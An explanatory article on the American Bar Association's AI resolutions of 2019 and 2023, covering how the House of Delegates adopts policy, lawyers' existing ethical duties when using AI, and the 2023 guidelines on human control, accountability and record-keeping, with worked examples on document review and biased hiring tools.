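# The American Bar Association's AI resolutions of 2019 and 2023

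## How the ABA makes policy, and what a resolution can do

The American Bar Association (ABA) is the largest voluntary association of lawyers in the United States. In August 2019 its policy-making body, the House of Delegates, adopted Resolution 112, which urges courts and lawyers to address the ethical and legal issues that arise when lawyers use artificial intelligence (AI) in their practice. In February 2023 the House adopted Resolution 604, which applies to everyone who designs, deploys or uses AI systems, in any industry. It sets out guidelines on human control, accountability and record-keeping, and urges legislators and regulators to follow them too. Neither resolution is binding, so a lawyer or company that ignores one does not in itself break a professional rule or a law.

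The sponsors of Resolution 604 described AI as technology that lets computers do work that used to take human thought, such as predicting things or reaching conclusions. Much of it relies on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules a person wrote. With black-box AI, people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the system gets from one to the other. Explainability is how well someone can explain why an AI system gave a particular output. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content. The best-known example, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022, three years after the first resolution and about ten weeks before the second.

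### The House of Delegates

The ABA accredits law schools, runs continuing education for lawyers and lobbies in Washington. Its House of Delegates decides what the ABA can say in its own name. The House dates from 1936 (ABA Journal, *A House in Order*) and meets twice a year, at the Midyear Meeting in February and the Annual Meeting in August. It had 596 delegates in February 2020 (American Bar Association, *ABA House meets Feb. 17 with access to justice efforts*, 2020) and 591 when it voted on Resolution 604 (American Bar Association, *ABA House adopts host of new policies*, 2023).

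About two-thirds of the delegates represent state, local and special-focus bar associations, according to the D.C. Bar's *ABA House of Delegates Service*. The ABA's sections and divisions, its groups for particular fields such as antitrust or litigation, also have seats. So the technology and cybersecurity lawyers behind the two AI resolutions needed votes from delegates who mostly practiced in other fields.

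Each proposal has a sponsor, usually a section, committee, task force or state bar. The American Bar Association's *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal* (2026) records an exception in February 2026, when two individual members had a resolution adopted under their own names. The sponsor drafts the Resolution and a supporting Report, looks for co-sponsors, and files the package well before the meeting. The deadline for the February 2020 meeting was November 20, 2019, according to the Guam Bar Association's *Report on the ABA Annual Meeting*, a memorandum on the August 2019 session.

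The Committee on Rules and Calendar then brings the agenda to the House. The House passes the items on the consent calendar in one motion, except any that someone removes by the deadline. The other items go to the floor, where a delegate moves the resolution and others speak for or against it. Sponsors can revise their text before the vote, and delegates can amend it during the debate. If a voice vote leaves the chair in doubt, the delegates stand for a count. ABA Journal's *ABA House approves model regulatory objectives for nontraditional legal services* reported that this happened in early 2016, when delegates voted 276 to 191 against postponing a disputed measure on nontraditional legal services.

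Such fights are unusual. The February 2026 journal lists 32 items, and the House voted down none of them, though one sponsor withdrew a proposal. The House does sometimes reject proposals. On the day it adopted Resolution 604, it voted down a plan to drop the admissions-test requirement for law schools. Still, most proposals that reach a vote seem to pass, so adoption is fairly weak evidence of enthusiasm. It may show only that nobody organized against the text, or that the sponsor had dealt with objections beforehand.

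### What a complete file holds

The American Bar Association's *Resolution 604* (2023) is a good example of a complete resolution file. It opens with one page of "Resolved" text. The 21 numbered pages that follow contain the Report with its appendix of laws and studies (16 pages), a general information form (four pages) and an executive summary (one page).

The form is the dullest part and the most useful for working out how the Resolution came about. Its thirteen items include the dates on which each group voted to back the proposal:

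- November 16, 2022: the Tort, Trial & Insurance Practice Section
- November 19: the Standing Committee on Law and National Security
- December 2: the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force, which was the sponsor, and the Antitrust Law Section
- December 20: the Section of Science & Technology Law (the SciTech Section), which had sponsored Resolution 112 in 2019

Two of the co-sponsors signed on before the sponsor had voted. The Task Force also had to name on the form which of the ABA's four official goals the Resolution would advance, and it chose the rule of law. It gave the cost to the association as "None" and listed sixteen ABA groups, including itself, under referrals. In the executive summary, it entered "None" under minority views.

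Drafting continued after those votes. The Report cites an article about ChatGPT published on January 31, 2023, six days before the House met. The co-sponsors had agreed to back the proposal weeks earlier, so they presumably never vouched for every line of the final Report. The House tightened its rules in February 2026, and sponsors must now properly check the citations in both the Resolution and the Report and have a lawful basis for using them.

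The file also refers to older policies by code, as in 19A112 and 22M700. The American Bar Association's *Legislative Issues* (2005) explains the format. The first two digits are the year, the letter is A for the Annual Meeting or M for the Midyear, and the rest is the report number at that meeting. So 19A112 is the AI resolution of August 2019, and Resolution 604 would be 23M604. The policy coded 22M700, from February 2022, urges governments not to use pretrial risk assessment tools, which courts use to estimate the risk a defendant poses before trial, unless the data behind them is transparent, public and validated.

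The prefix is worth keeping because the House reuses resolution numbers. In February 2020, six months after the AI vote, "Resolution 112" was a proposal on voting barriers facing Native Americans and Alaska Natives. In February 2026, "Resolution 604" was a measure against the gun industry's legal immunity.

### Which words become policy

ABA practice suggests that only the Resolved text of a resolution is policy. When the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force set out "existing ABA policy" in its Report, it gave the Resolved language of 19A112 and 22M700 and nothing from the Reports behind them. The ABA's news release on the February 2023 meeting made the same distinction, describing a report "accompanying the new policy". This usage is consistent, though it is weaker evidence than a rule of procedure would be.

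In its Report on Resolution 604, the Task Force wrote that the Resolution "states" that it is not appropriate to shift legal responsibility to a computer or an "algorithm", but the Resolved text has no such sentence. Anyone who quotes that line as ABA policy is quoting the sponsors. The Report is also not a safe guide to older policies, because it leaves out 22M700's requirement that validation demonstrate the absence of racial and other bias. The fuller wording appears on the form, five pages later.

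### Four kinds of document

A resolution is one of four kinds of ABA document that a lawyer reading about AI is likely to come across, and the four differ greatly in force.

| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| House resolution | The House of Delegates, by vote | Official ABA policy; urges action and binds no one |
| Model Rules of Professional Conduct | The House of Delegates, by vote | Bind lawyers only where a state adopts them |
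| Formal ethics opinion | The ABA's ethics committee, without a House vote | Interprets the Model Rules; courts and regulators may follow it or not |
| Task force report | The task force | Gives its authors' views; not ABA policy unless the House makes it so |

Among ABA policies, only the Model Rules can directly affect a lawyer's license, and only after a state acts on them. They guide the state bodies that regulate lawyers but carry no licensing authority (Legal News, 2016). The House amends them by the same kind of vote it takes on any resolution. In August 2023, after a long debate, it voted 216 to 102 to amend Rule 1.16, which covers when a lawyer must turn down or drop a client, according to Legal News' *ABA House of Delegates strengthens rule on duty of lawyers*. The vote alone did not change the rules that lawyers in states such as Ohio or Texas must follow.

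An ethics opinion creates no new duty, but it can matter more to a practicing lawyer than a resolution does because it explains how the committee interprets rules that the lawyer's state may already enforce. Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, is the ABA's ethics opinion on generative AI.

### What a non-binding text is good for

A resolution mainly gives the ABA a position to lobby for. Once the House of Delegates adopts a resolution, it becomes official policy and the ABA may lobby for it on its members' behalf, according to the Federalist Society's *ABA House of Delegates Will Consider Recommendations on Judicial Nominations* (2013). The Federalist Society is a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group that scrutinizes the ABA. The ABA's lobbyists still work from adopted policy. ABA Journal's *Help set the ABA’s new advocacy agenda in D.C* (2026) reports that the association's Governmental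 Affairs Office asked members first to rank issues that fit current ABA priorities and policies, and then to suggest others, some of which might require new policies.

One delegate, Al Harvey of the Senior Lawyers Division, made the same point in the debate on Resolution 604. He told the House that lawmakers were trying to write rules on AI and that the ABA needed its own policy. The Federalist Society's *ABA Adopts Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying, "We need to have a seat at the table." The Cybersecurity Legal Task Force had already stated on the form that it would send the Resolution to members of Congress, state legislators and company executives. It also encouraged the ABA to use the text in amicus briefs, the arguments that outsiders file in other people's court cases.

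ABA policy can also have informal influence. Legal Tech Monitor's *ABA House of Delegates approves sweeping policy changes for courts* (2026) describes it as a frequent roadmap for state supreme courts, bar regulators, law schools and employers when they update their own standards. That is plausible for ethics and court procedure, where those bodies already look to the ABA. It is less plausible for a resolution aimed at software companies, which don't habitually do so.

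A section's views do not represent the ABA's position without approval from the House or the ABA's Board of Governors. On June 10, 2019, two months before the House took up Resolution 112, the SciTech Section answered a request for information from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, which was planning the federal role in technical standards for AI. *Comments of the American Bar Association Section of Science & Technology Law* (2019) states in its cover letter, and again on its first page, that neither body had approved the views in it, so they "should not be construed as representing the position of the Association". The warning was not specific to AI, as the ABA Section of Administrative Law and Regulatory Practice used nearly identical words in comments to the White House budget office on an unrelated subject.

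The SciTech Section wanted industry to lead on AI standards through voluntary consensus, and governments to limit mandatory requirements. It warned NIST against "front-running" a consensus that industry and other groups had not yet reached. It also conceded that neither the ABA nor any other legal professional body had set specific requirements for the use of AI. NIST could weigh these comments as the opinion of some well-informed lawyers, but not as the view of the ABA.

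### The duties already in place before 2019

Lawyers had relevant duties even without AI-specific requirements, and most of the SciTech Section's argument about lawyers relied on existing Model Rules. Two of the relevant changes to those rules date from 2012.

Rule 1.1 requires a lawyer to be competent. Under Comment 8 to that rule, staying competent includes keeping abreast of "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". The comment doesn't mention AI, but an AI tool that a lawyer chooses to use is a relevant technology.

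Rule 5.3 makes lawyers responsible for supervising nonlawyers who help them. In 2012 its title changed from "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance". The SciTech Section told NIST the change had clarified that the rule covers nonlawyers "whether human or not", which would include AI.

The ABA Commission on Ethics 20/20, which proposed the new title, gave a different reason in its summary report, and the SciTech Section reproduced that reason in a footnote. The Commission wanted to stress that a lawyer who uses "nonlawyers outside the firm" should take reasonable steps to see that their work fits the lawyer's own obligations, which sounds like a concern about outsourcing. The SciTech Section relied on later commentary for the "human or not" reading, citing two sets of teaching materials for lawyers and a student note in the *Cardozo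 Law Review*.

The reading is still reasonable. The examples in Comment 3 to the rule include cloud computing, which machines largely perform, and "assistance" fits software better than "assistants" does. But lawyers interpreted the rule this way afterwards, and in 2019 no House vote had endorsed that interpretation.

The SciTech Section also cited a newer provision, Rule 8.4(g), which the ABA adopted in August 2016. The rule makes it professional misconduct for a lawyer to engage in harassment or discrimination in connection with the practice of law. The Section argued that a tool trained on biased data will give biased results, so lawyers in states with such a rule must consider whether their use of AI is consistent with it. Almost three years after the ABA's vote, the Section counted about 20 states that had some variation of Rule 8.4 and several others that were still considering whether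 to adopt the new version.

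## The 2019 resolution on AI in legal practice

On August 12, 2019, the House of Delegates met in San Francisco and adopted Resolution 112. The text is one sentence long and names three groups of issues for courts and lawyers to address:

- bias, explainability and transparency, where AI makes decisions automatically
- ethical and beneficial use of AI
- control and oversight of AI and of the vendors that provide it

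The Resolution defines none of these terms. Transparency usually means openness about a tool's data and workings. Explainability is different, since a vendor can disclose a lot about a tool even if nobody can explain its individual outputs. The word "beneficial" matters because the SciTech Section thought lawyers could fail their clients by not using AI as well as by using it badly. The Resolution presumably mentions vendors because most law firms buy AI instead of building it.

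### Five added words

The SciTech Section's draft did not include the words "in the practice of law". The House added them, according to LawNext, a blog by the lawyer and journalist Robert Ambrogi, but the change probably came from the Section itself. According to the Guam Bar Association's memorandum on the meeting, Richard L. Field of New Jersey moved the resolution, Myles Link of Arizona spoke in favor, and nobody spoke against it. The memorandum lists the resolution as "adopted as revised", but uses "adopted as amended" when delegates voted for a change from the floor, as they did on a pay-equity proposal.

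The words "in the practice of law" limit the 2019 Resolution to AI used in legal work, excluding other uses such as hiring software and medical diagnosis.

But the new wording fits courts badly. A judge who consults a risk score before sentencing someone isn't practicing law in the ordinary sense, so a strict reader could conclude that the text doesn't cover a judge's own use of AI. The Section surely meant to include judges, since the Resolution addresses courts by name and the Report promised work on how courts should use AI.

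### Seven uses of AI

Goldsmith, a columnist for the *Law Gazette*, a magazine for solicitors in England and Wales, wrote that the Report was the part worth reading. Much of it seems to come from *Legal Ethics in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2019 paper by Cerny, Delchin and Nguyen. The paper opens with two sentences that LawNext later quoted from the Report, and it describes the same seven uses of AI, in the same order, that Goldsmith found there. It gives only the three authors' names, so it is unclear whether they held posts in the SciTech Section or helped to write the Report. The paper is good evidence of what the Section had in mind, but not of the Report's exact wording.

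Cerny and colleagues described the seven uses like this:

- **Electronic discovery**, the search through digital files for evidence in a lawsuit. A lawyer labels a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software extends the pattern to the rest. Lawyers call this predictive coding.
- **Litigation analysis.** Software predicts how a case will end from past rulings, court dockets and jury verdicts.
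- **Contract management.** Software flags renewal deadlines and important clauses.
- **Due diligence.** Software finds and summarizes key clauses in the contracts that lawyers must check before a corporate deal.
- **Detection of wrongdoing.** Software searches company records for signs of misconduct. In one test on the emails of Enron executives, it picked up tension among employees that correlated with a questionable deal.
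- **Legal research.** Software answers questions in ordinary language. A program called Ross Intelligence could also write a brief memo.
- **Detection of deception.** One experimental system spotted lies with 92 percent accuracy in a test run, but courtroom versions were still in development.

Nearly all of these tools sorted, searched or predicted. Only the Ross memos came close to what generative AI would later do. Lawyers in 2019 had to worry much more about software missing a document or wrongly predicting a case's outcome than about it inventing a precedent.

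### One tool and five duties

The Section applied existing duties under the Model Rules both to using AI and to choosing not to use it. Suppose, for example, that a law firm defending a company in a contract dispute has 400,000 emails to review. A vendor offers a predictive coding tool that runs on the vendor's own servers.

**Competence (Rule 1.1).** The firm should know that such tools exist and consider whether one would help this client, but it doesn't have to buy one. Patrick Law Group's *The ABA Speaks on AI*, the fullest published summary of the Report, states that AI was not yet a required standard of care. If the firm does buy the tool, its lawyers need to understand roughly how it gets its results, though not the mathematics. In this case, they need to know that the software copies the judgments in the labeled sample, so careless labeling will cause errors throughout the collection.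 By early 2020, thirty-six states had adopted the technology wording of Rule 1.1, according to *The ABA Tackles Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Nelson and Simek, 2020), so this duty already applied in most states.

Rule 1.4, on communication, requires a lawyer to "reasonably consult" the client about how to pursue the client's goals. In Goldsmith's summary, the Report goes further and says the lawyer should explain the tool's risks and limits and get the client's informed approval before using it. If the firm chooses to review the emails by hand, it may have to tell the client that too. Two months earlier, the ABA Section of Science & Technology Law had taken a milder position, writing to NIST that lawyers should tell clients about AI's benefits and risks to the extent that Rule 1.4 requires. The Section's position seems more workable. Lawyers don't ask clients for permission to use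 a search engine, and a separate consent for every AI feature would soon become a formality.

**Fees (Rule 1.5).** If reviewers read 50 emails an hour at $60 an hour, reading everything takes 8,000 hours and costs $480,000. If the tool costs $50,000 and leaves 60,000 emails for people to read, the total falls to $122,000. A firm that bills the larger sum without mentioning the cheaper option may be charging an unreasonable fee, though Cerny and colleagues called this only arguable.

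In a podcast interview with Nelson and Simek (2019), *ABA Passes Resolution Urging Legal Profession to Study Legal and Ethical Issues*, Ed Walters said that having paralegals review tens of millions of pages by hand probably breaches Rule 1.3, the duty of diligence, when software is faster, cheaper and more accurate. Walters was then chief executive of Fastcase, a legal research company that sold AI-based tools to law firms, so he had a commercial interest in that reading.

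**Confidentiality (Rule 1.6).** The emails will leave the firm's control. Cerny and colleagues suggested asking the vendor what information it will receive, how it will store it, what security it has and who will have access. Rourk (2020), a Dallas lawyer, added in *ABA Resolution*, an article on the vote, that a tool that learns from client documents may absorb confidential information that is then difficult or impossible to remove. The earlier questions can miss this problem, so the firm should also ask whether the vendor will use the emails to train its product.

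Under Rules 5.1 and 5.3, which cover supervision, the firm must make sure that the tool's work is accurate and complete. One way to check is to read a random sample of the emails the tool rejected. If lawyers read 1,500 of 340,000 rejected emails and find 15 relevant ones, the miss rate is about 1 percent, so roughly 3,400 of the rejected emails are relevant. Neither the Model Rules nor the published summaries of the Report give an acceptable miss rate.

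Supervision can also extend to people at the AI provider. The ABA Section of Science & Technology Law had told NIST that a lawyer may need to direct someone who works there, much as a lawyer might negotiate terms with a cloud company.

Goldsmith noted the Section's warning that lawyers should not use AI for some tasks and must know which tasks those are. Cerny and colleagues gave the same warning but leaned toward using AI, quoting a commentator who thought lawyers were more likely to use it too little than to rely on it too much. Their conclusion that professional ethics requires lawyers to embrace AI is hard to reconcile with their observation that AI did not appear to be the standard of care in any area of practice.

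The ABA's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI still covers all five duties, according to WashU Law's *Legal Ethics*, and adds candor toward the court.

### Bias, black boxes and vendors

The Section also wrote of a "genuine concern" that AI may reflect the prejudices of the people who develop and train it. Cerny and colleagues had used the same words in February, with two examples that probably also appear in the Report.

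One was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to talk by imitating its users. Nelson and Simek recalled that users fed it racist and homophobic comments in 2016 and that Microsoft withdrew it in less than 24 hours. They asked readers to imagine the same thing happening to a chatbot on a law firm's website.

The other example was COMPAS, software that some courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that it was biased against African Americans. In his interview with Nelson and Simek, Walters brought up Loomis, a Wisconsin case about such software. The vendor refused to tell the defense how the software had reached its result because the method was a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court let the outcome stand, reasoning that the judge had made an independent decision. Walters remembered Loomis as a bail case, but it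 concerned a six-year prison sentence.

Rourk observed that the bias in all the Section's examples was inadvertent. The developers didn't intend it, but users deliberately corrupted Tay. A bigger weakness is that neither example involves a lawyer serving a client. Tay was a consumer product, and COMPAS is a tool for courts, which fit awkwardly within the Resolution's final wording. Walters had a better example for practicing lawyers. He estimated that about two-thirds of American law predates the civil rights era, so a research tool that learns from old opinions may learn racist and misogynistic reasoning along with the law.

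The Section's main advice was to avoid black-box tools and choose ones that can explain their output. It also offered a list of questions for vendors, which, according to Patrick Law Group, should help a lawyer learn how the tool works, find likely sources of bias, judge whether it would benefit the client, and check that the vendor keeps adequate records and controls. Some bias is probably unavoidable, but a lawyer who knows about it can allow for it when reading the results.

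This works only if the vendor answers and the lawyer can judge the answer. In *7 Questions Lawyers Should Ask Vendors About Their AI Products*, a separate article from the same year, Grossman and Morrison warned that vendors can make claims to lawyers with little risk of cross-examination. Sanjeev Kumar, a Texas patent attorney, wrote in the State Bar of Texas journal *Circuits* (2019) that most AI makers will not disclose how their systems work, partly for competitive reasons, and that some may not fully understand them. Unlike a law firm choosing a product, a defendant with a COMPAS score can't walk away from a vendor that won't answer.

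### The criticism and the missing standard

Walters hoped the ABA was signaling that AI is "presumptively ethical". He said firms had long treated ethics as a reason to hold back, and that it could also be a reason to move forward. Sharon Nelson, one of the hosts, disagreed because she thought AI had to meet conditions first, and that black-box tools often failed to meet them. The resolution's wording is closer to Nelson's view, since it calls on lawyers to address problems without presuming the answers, although the word "beneficial" gives Walters's view a little support.

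Ambrogi made a more basic complaint on LawNext, that neither the Resolution nor the Report offered much detail on how courts and lawyers should address the issues. Kumar made the same criticism in Circuits four months later, in very similar words.

They were right about the Resolution, because a court could satisfy it just by holding a meeting. The Report is a little better, because lawyers can take specific steps by asking vendors its questions and discussing the answers with clients. But the Report isn't ABA policy, and the summaries by Goldsmith and Patrick Law Group mention no comparable advice for judges. The Resolution could have been more specific even though it was non-binding. In April 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission had published guidelines that were also non-binding, and Nelson and Simek listed concrete requirements from them, including human oversight,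 good data governance and systems that can cope with errors.

One aim of the Report was to raise awareness, and the Section hoped the Resolution would encourage training for lawyers, which it did to some extent. Thompson (2021), in *Technology and Professional Responsibility*, a webinar for law teachers, presented the Report's list of uses and related AI to the rules on competence, communication, confidentiality, supervision and misconduct.

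The Section also said it planned to study "a possible model standard for legal and ethical usage of AI" with other ABA groups. This was its best answer to Ambrogi, since a standard could have defined an acceptable check on a document-review tool.

Two days after the vote, Nelson (2019), in *ABA House of Delegates Passes Resolution Re*, praised the Section for "forming a working group". In January 2020, Nelson and Simek repeated the praise but described the group as still "to be established". They expected it to define guidelines and perhaps bring a model standard to the House. There is no public trace of such a standard or a draft of one. When the House adopted Resolution 604 in February 2023, ABA Journal's *ABA House adopts 3 guidelines to improve use of artificial intelligence* listed only two other AI measures that the House had considered, Resolution 112 and the 2022 policy on pretrial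 risk assessment tools.

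## The 2023 resolution on those who build and use AI

The ABA's next AI policy, Resolution 700 (22M700), concerned governments' use of pretrial risk assessment tools. The House of Delegates adopted it by 322 votes to 30 in February 2022. According to ABA Journal's *Pretrial risk-assessment tools should only be used if they're transparent and unbiased* (2022), its sponsors were the National Bar Association, a mainly African American lawyers' group, and the ABA's criminal justice and civil rights sections. Stephen Saltzburg, the law professor who introduced it, told the House that the tools "can be dangerous, although well intentioned", because they are only as good as the data behind them.

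That data includes a defendant's age at first arrest, past convictions, missed court dates, and job or education. Suppose the police patrol one neighborhood twice as heavily as another where people commit crimes at the same rate. Residents of the first neighborhood will have more arrests and will tend to be younger at their first arrest, so a tool that relies on arrest records will give them higher risk scores.

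Resolution 700 requires public data, validated as free of bias, and calls for independent evaluators to keep checking each tool's effects. Many places would not have met these standards. ABA Journal cited a 2019 review by the Pretrial Justice Institute in which two-thirds of US counties reported using such tools. Only 45 percent of those counties reported having studies to confirm that the tools were still accurate, and even an accurate tool can be biased.

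Resolution 604, which the House adopted in New Orleans on February 6, 2023, is much broader but sets no conditions as specific as these. It has three guidelines for organizations that "design, develop, deploy, and use" AI, followed by an appeal to lawmakers. The word "bias" doesn't appear in the Resolved text. In a footnote to the Report, the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force listed bias, privacy and access to justice among the issues that might suit future resolutions.

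### Human control

Under the first guideline, Developers should ensure that their AI is "subject to human authority, oversight, and control". The Resolution defines Developers as developers, integrators, suppliers and operators, so a hospital that runs a diagnostic system probably counts as a Developer. The Task Force thought human control mattered because machine learning systems learn from data without explicit instructions, and because organizations increasingly use them to make decisions about jobs, loans, bail and housing.

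The Resolution doesn't define authority, oversight or control, or explain how much of each is enough. For example, a recruiter might receive 500 AI scores a day and be able to override any of them. If she spends five seconds on each, she has authority over the results, but it's doubtful that she controls them. In *AI That Glitters Is Not Gold*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kuilman (2025) asked what meaningful control of AI would require and whether it was achievable.

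Weapons raise the same problem. The Task Force's list of recent AI innovations included tests in which military systems identified and targeted adversaries without human intervention. The Task Force didn't explain whether such a weapon would satisfy the guideline if, for example, an officer approved the mission but not each target. It knew the field, since one of its co-chairs, Maureen Kelly, was with the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, according to the Federalist Society, and the Report cites several defense and intelligence documents.

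### Accountability and reasonable measures

The argument for the accountability guideline is that an injured person can sue a human being or a corporation, but robots and algorithms are property and have no comparable legal status. If a company could shift the blame to its software, the injured person would have nobody to sue. The Task Force therefore concluded that people and companies must be accountable for the harm their AI causes.

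Existing law seems consistent with this. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* notes that defendants may argue that a machine's recommendation reduces their responsibility. But courts would still ask the usual negligence questions, such as whether the defendant had a duty of care and whether the harm was foreseeable.

Under the adopted text, responsible people and organizations are "accountable for the consequences caused by their use" of AI, including any injury the law recognizes, "unless they have taken reasonable measures to mitigate against that harm or injury". This is close to negligence, under which people pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability they pay however careful they were.

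Negligence is a defensible choice. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gave a qualified defense of it for companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build AI products. But the Task Force didn't explain in the Report why it preferred this approach to strict liability, and it left some practical questions open:

- **Who has to prove what?** In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person must prove that the defendant was careless. The word "unless" suggests that under Resolution 604 the company would have to prove that it was careful.
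- **When must the measures happen?** "Mitigate" could include limiting the damage afterwards. ABA Journal paraphrased the exception as reasonable steps "to prevent harm or injury", which is stricter.
- **Reasonable by what standard?** The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that courts often decide cases years after the events. They will have to judge what was reasonable at the time, even though the technology and industry practice have since changed.

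A bigger gap concerns companies that build AI but don't use it themselves. The guidelines on control and record-keeping apply to "Developers", but the accountability guideline doesn't use that term and covers consequences of "their use" of AI. Lawyers often treat a change of term as deliberate. On that reading, a company that only builds and sells a system isn't accountable under this guideline for what its customers do with it.

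Some evidence also supports the broader reading. The Resolution urges organizations that design and develop AI to follow all the guidelines. Its wording also seems to have changed late, since the version in the body of the Report covers injury from "their use" of AI, while the adopted version covers injury from "their actions or use". The word "actions" may be meant to include building a system. But injury from those actions is still only an example of the consequences of use, so the change doesn't clearly solve the problem.

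*American Bar Association Adopts New AI Accountability Resolution* (2023), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC two days after the vote, described the policy as holding those who develop AI accountable. The sponsors probably meant this, but a developer's lawyer could fairly argue otherwise. The ambiguity matters because software companies have already been hard to sue. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* attributes this partly to tort law's focus on physical harm, though it suggests AI may end that protection.

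The Task Force wrote in a footnote that the component-part doctrine would apply to parts suppliers, so a company that makes a sound component isn't liable when a defect in someone else's larger product hurts people. For example, a firm that supplies good bolts isn't liable for injuries caused by a car company's badly designed braking system.

This is harder to apply to AI. An engineer can test whether a bolt is defective by checking it against its specification, but a general-purpose language model has no single intended use and may work well in a translation app and badly in a hiring tool. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, found that AI's wide range of uses can make it harder to assign legal responsibility along a complex supply chain. The footnote doesn't resolve this problem, and it isn't ABA policy.

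### Records and trade secrets

Under the third guideline, Developers should ensure transparency and traceability, "while protecting associated intellectual property, by documenting key decisions" about the design and risk of their data sets, procedures and outcomes. The purpose of the documentation is to provide transparency and traceability. ABA Journal changed the meaning when it reported that Developers should "protect related intellectual property by documenting key decisions", which makes the records sound like a way to guard trade secrets.

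The Task Force took a broader view of transparency in the Report. It drew on principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Under those principles, people should know when they are dealing with AI, and people affected by it should be able to understand and challenge the result. The Report also cites the White House's October 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, whose five principles include notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. A third source was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which contains the line "Accountability presupposes transparency" and was published only weeks before the vote.

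The Resolved text includes none of those protections for affected people. A company could plausibly satisfy the guideline by keeping good records and never showing them to outsiders. The Task Force could have asked for disclosure without exposing trade secrets, since the OECD principles it quoted generally don't require companies to reveal source code or proprietary data.

Resolution 700 is much stricter on this point, because it requires public disclosure of the data behind a pretrial tool. The vendor of a tool like COMPAS could not meet that condition while keeping the data secret, but it could cite the intellectual property wording in Resolution 604 to justify the secrecy. The Task Force wrote that the two policies were consistent. They are if Resolution 700 governs pretrial tools and Resolution 604 covers everything else, though the Report doesn't state this.

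### A biased hiring tool

The Task Force's example of AI bias was a résumé-screening program that Amazon abandoned. The software had analyzed the credentials of the company's existing staff, who were mostly men, and it discriminated against women for technical jobs such as software engineer.

Suppose a hospital chain buys a similar tool from a vendor, which built it on another company's language model. Over six months, 600 men and 400 women apply for technical jobs. The tool passes 180 of the men (30 percent) and 60 of the women (15 percent) to a recruiter. If the two groups were equally qualified, an unbiased tool that passed 30 percent of the men would have passed about 30 percent of the women, or 120, so about 60 women lost their chance of an interview.

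The hospital chain is accountable under Resolution 604 because it used the tool, and it can't shift responsibility to the algorithm. The vendor should have kept the tool under human control and documented its decisions, but it's unclear whether the accountability guideline covers the vendor. The company behind the language model might rely on the component-part doctrine if it could show that the model wasn't defective.

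The hospital chain's defense would depend on what it did about the risk of bias. It would have a good case if it had compared pass rates for men and women before launch, had recruiters read a sample of the rejected résumés, and stopped using the tool when the gap appeared. Its case would be much weaker if it had only accepted the vendor's assurance. The Report mentions a New York City law that bars AI hiring tools that haven't had a bias audit. Such an audit would help the defense, but Resolution 604 doesn't call for one.

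The reasonable-measures exception could be too generous for hiring. Under federal employment law in 2023, if a hiring test screened out disproportionately many women and the employer couldn't show that the test was job-related and necessary, rejected applicants could win without proving carelessness. A legislature that copied the ABA's exception into a hiring law might give employers a new defense.

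To find out why the tool failed, an investigator would need records. The Task Force advised Developers to write them at the time of each decision, and listed the main areas to cover. Applied to the hiring tool, the list looks like this:

| Area in the Report | What the records could show |
|---|---|
| Business | What the hospital chain wanted the tool to do, and how far recruiters relied on its scores |
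| Data | Whether the training résumés came mostly from men |
| Risk assessment | Whether anyone considered unintended bias before launch |
| Cybersecurity | Whether someone had tampered with the data or model |
| Design and development | Whether the vendor accepted a less fair model because it was more accurate overall |
| Testing | Whether testers saw the gap between men and women, and what they changed |
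| Deployment | Whether anyone checked pass rates once real people were applying |

The Task Force called this process root cause analysis. The investigator starts from the outcome, the low pass rate for women, and works back to its cause. If the testing records show equal pass rates, for example, the problem may have started after launch, perhaps because the hospital chain used the tool for jobs it wasn't designed for. If the records show the same gap, the vendor knew about the bias and sold the tool anyway.

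The deployment row is partly guesswork, because the Report gives only the word "Deployment" and no examples of what to record. The guideline also doesn't divide the documentation work between companies. The hospital chain operates the tool, so it counts as a Developer, but it can't document design choices that the vendor made years earlier. The guideline gives a rejected applicant no right to see the records or to learn that software screened her out. To get the records, she might have to sue and request them as evidence.

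### The appeal to lawmakers

In the last sentence of the Resolved text, the ABA asks Congress, federal agencies and the states' legislatures and regulators to apply the guidelines when they write laws and standards. EPIC considered this the most significant part of the policy. The list leaves out local governments, which is odd because Resolution 700 had named them and New York City's law was one of the Report's main examples of AI regulation.

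The adopted text of Resolution 604 doesn't mention courts either. *House of Delegates Resolutions* (2023), the American Bar Association's web page on the meeting, uses the phrases "the Courts" and "legal decisions" in its summary of the resolution, but neither is in the adopted text. The summary may preserve an earlier draft. The ABA can still use the guidelines in amicus briefs, as the Task Force had suggested.

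The resolution's appeal doesn't mention penalties or an enforcement agency, so states could pass very different laws and still claim to follow the ABA's guidelines. One state could require yearly bias audits and let injured people sue developers, while another could only require companies to keep records for their own use.

### The case for broad principles

Lucy Thomson, a founding member of the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force who later chaired the ABA's AI Task Force, introduced Resolution 604 in the House. According to the Federalist Society, she said the resolution "presents basic principles that should guide the development of AI". ABA Journal reported that she also told delegates that AI experts from across the association had spent the past year on it.

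There is a good argument for keeping such a resolution general, because details about AI go out of date quickly. The Report's examples of AI progress include Watson's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and self-driving cars that might reach the market in five to ten years. Generative AI gets little attention. The examples mention fake videos and an AI artwork that sold for over $400,000, but ChatGPT appears only in a footnote about client confidentiality. The Task Force warned there that human reviewers may read ChatGPT conversations, so a lawyer who types in a client's secrets could expose them. It added that the Resolution didn't change lawyers' professional duties. The three guidelines don't name specific technologies, so they apply equally to ChatGPT and a résumé screener.

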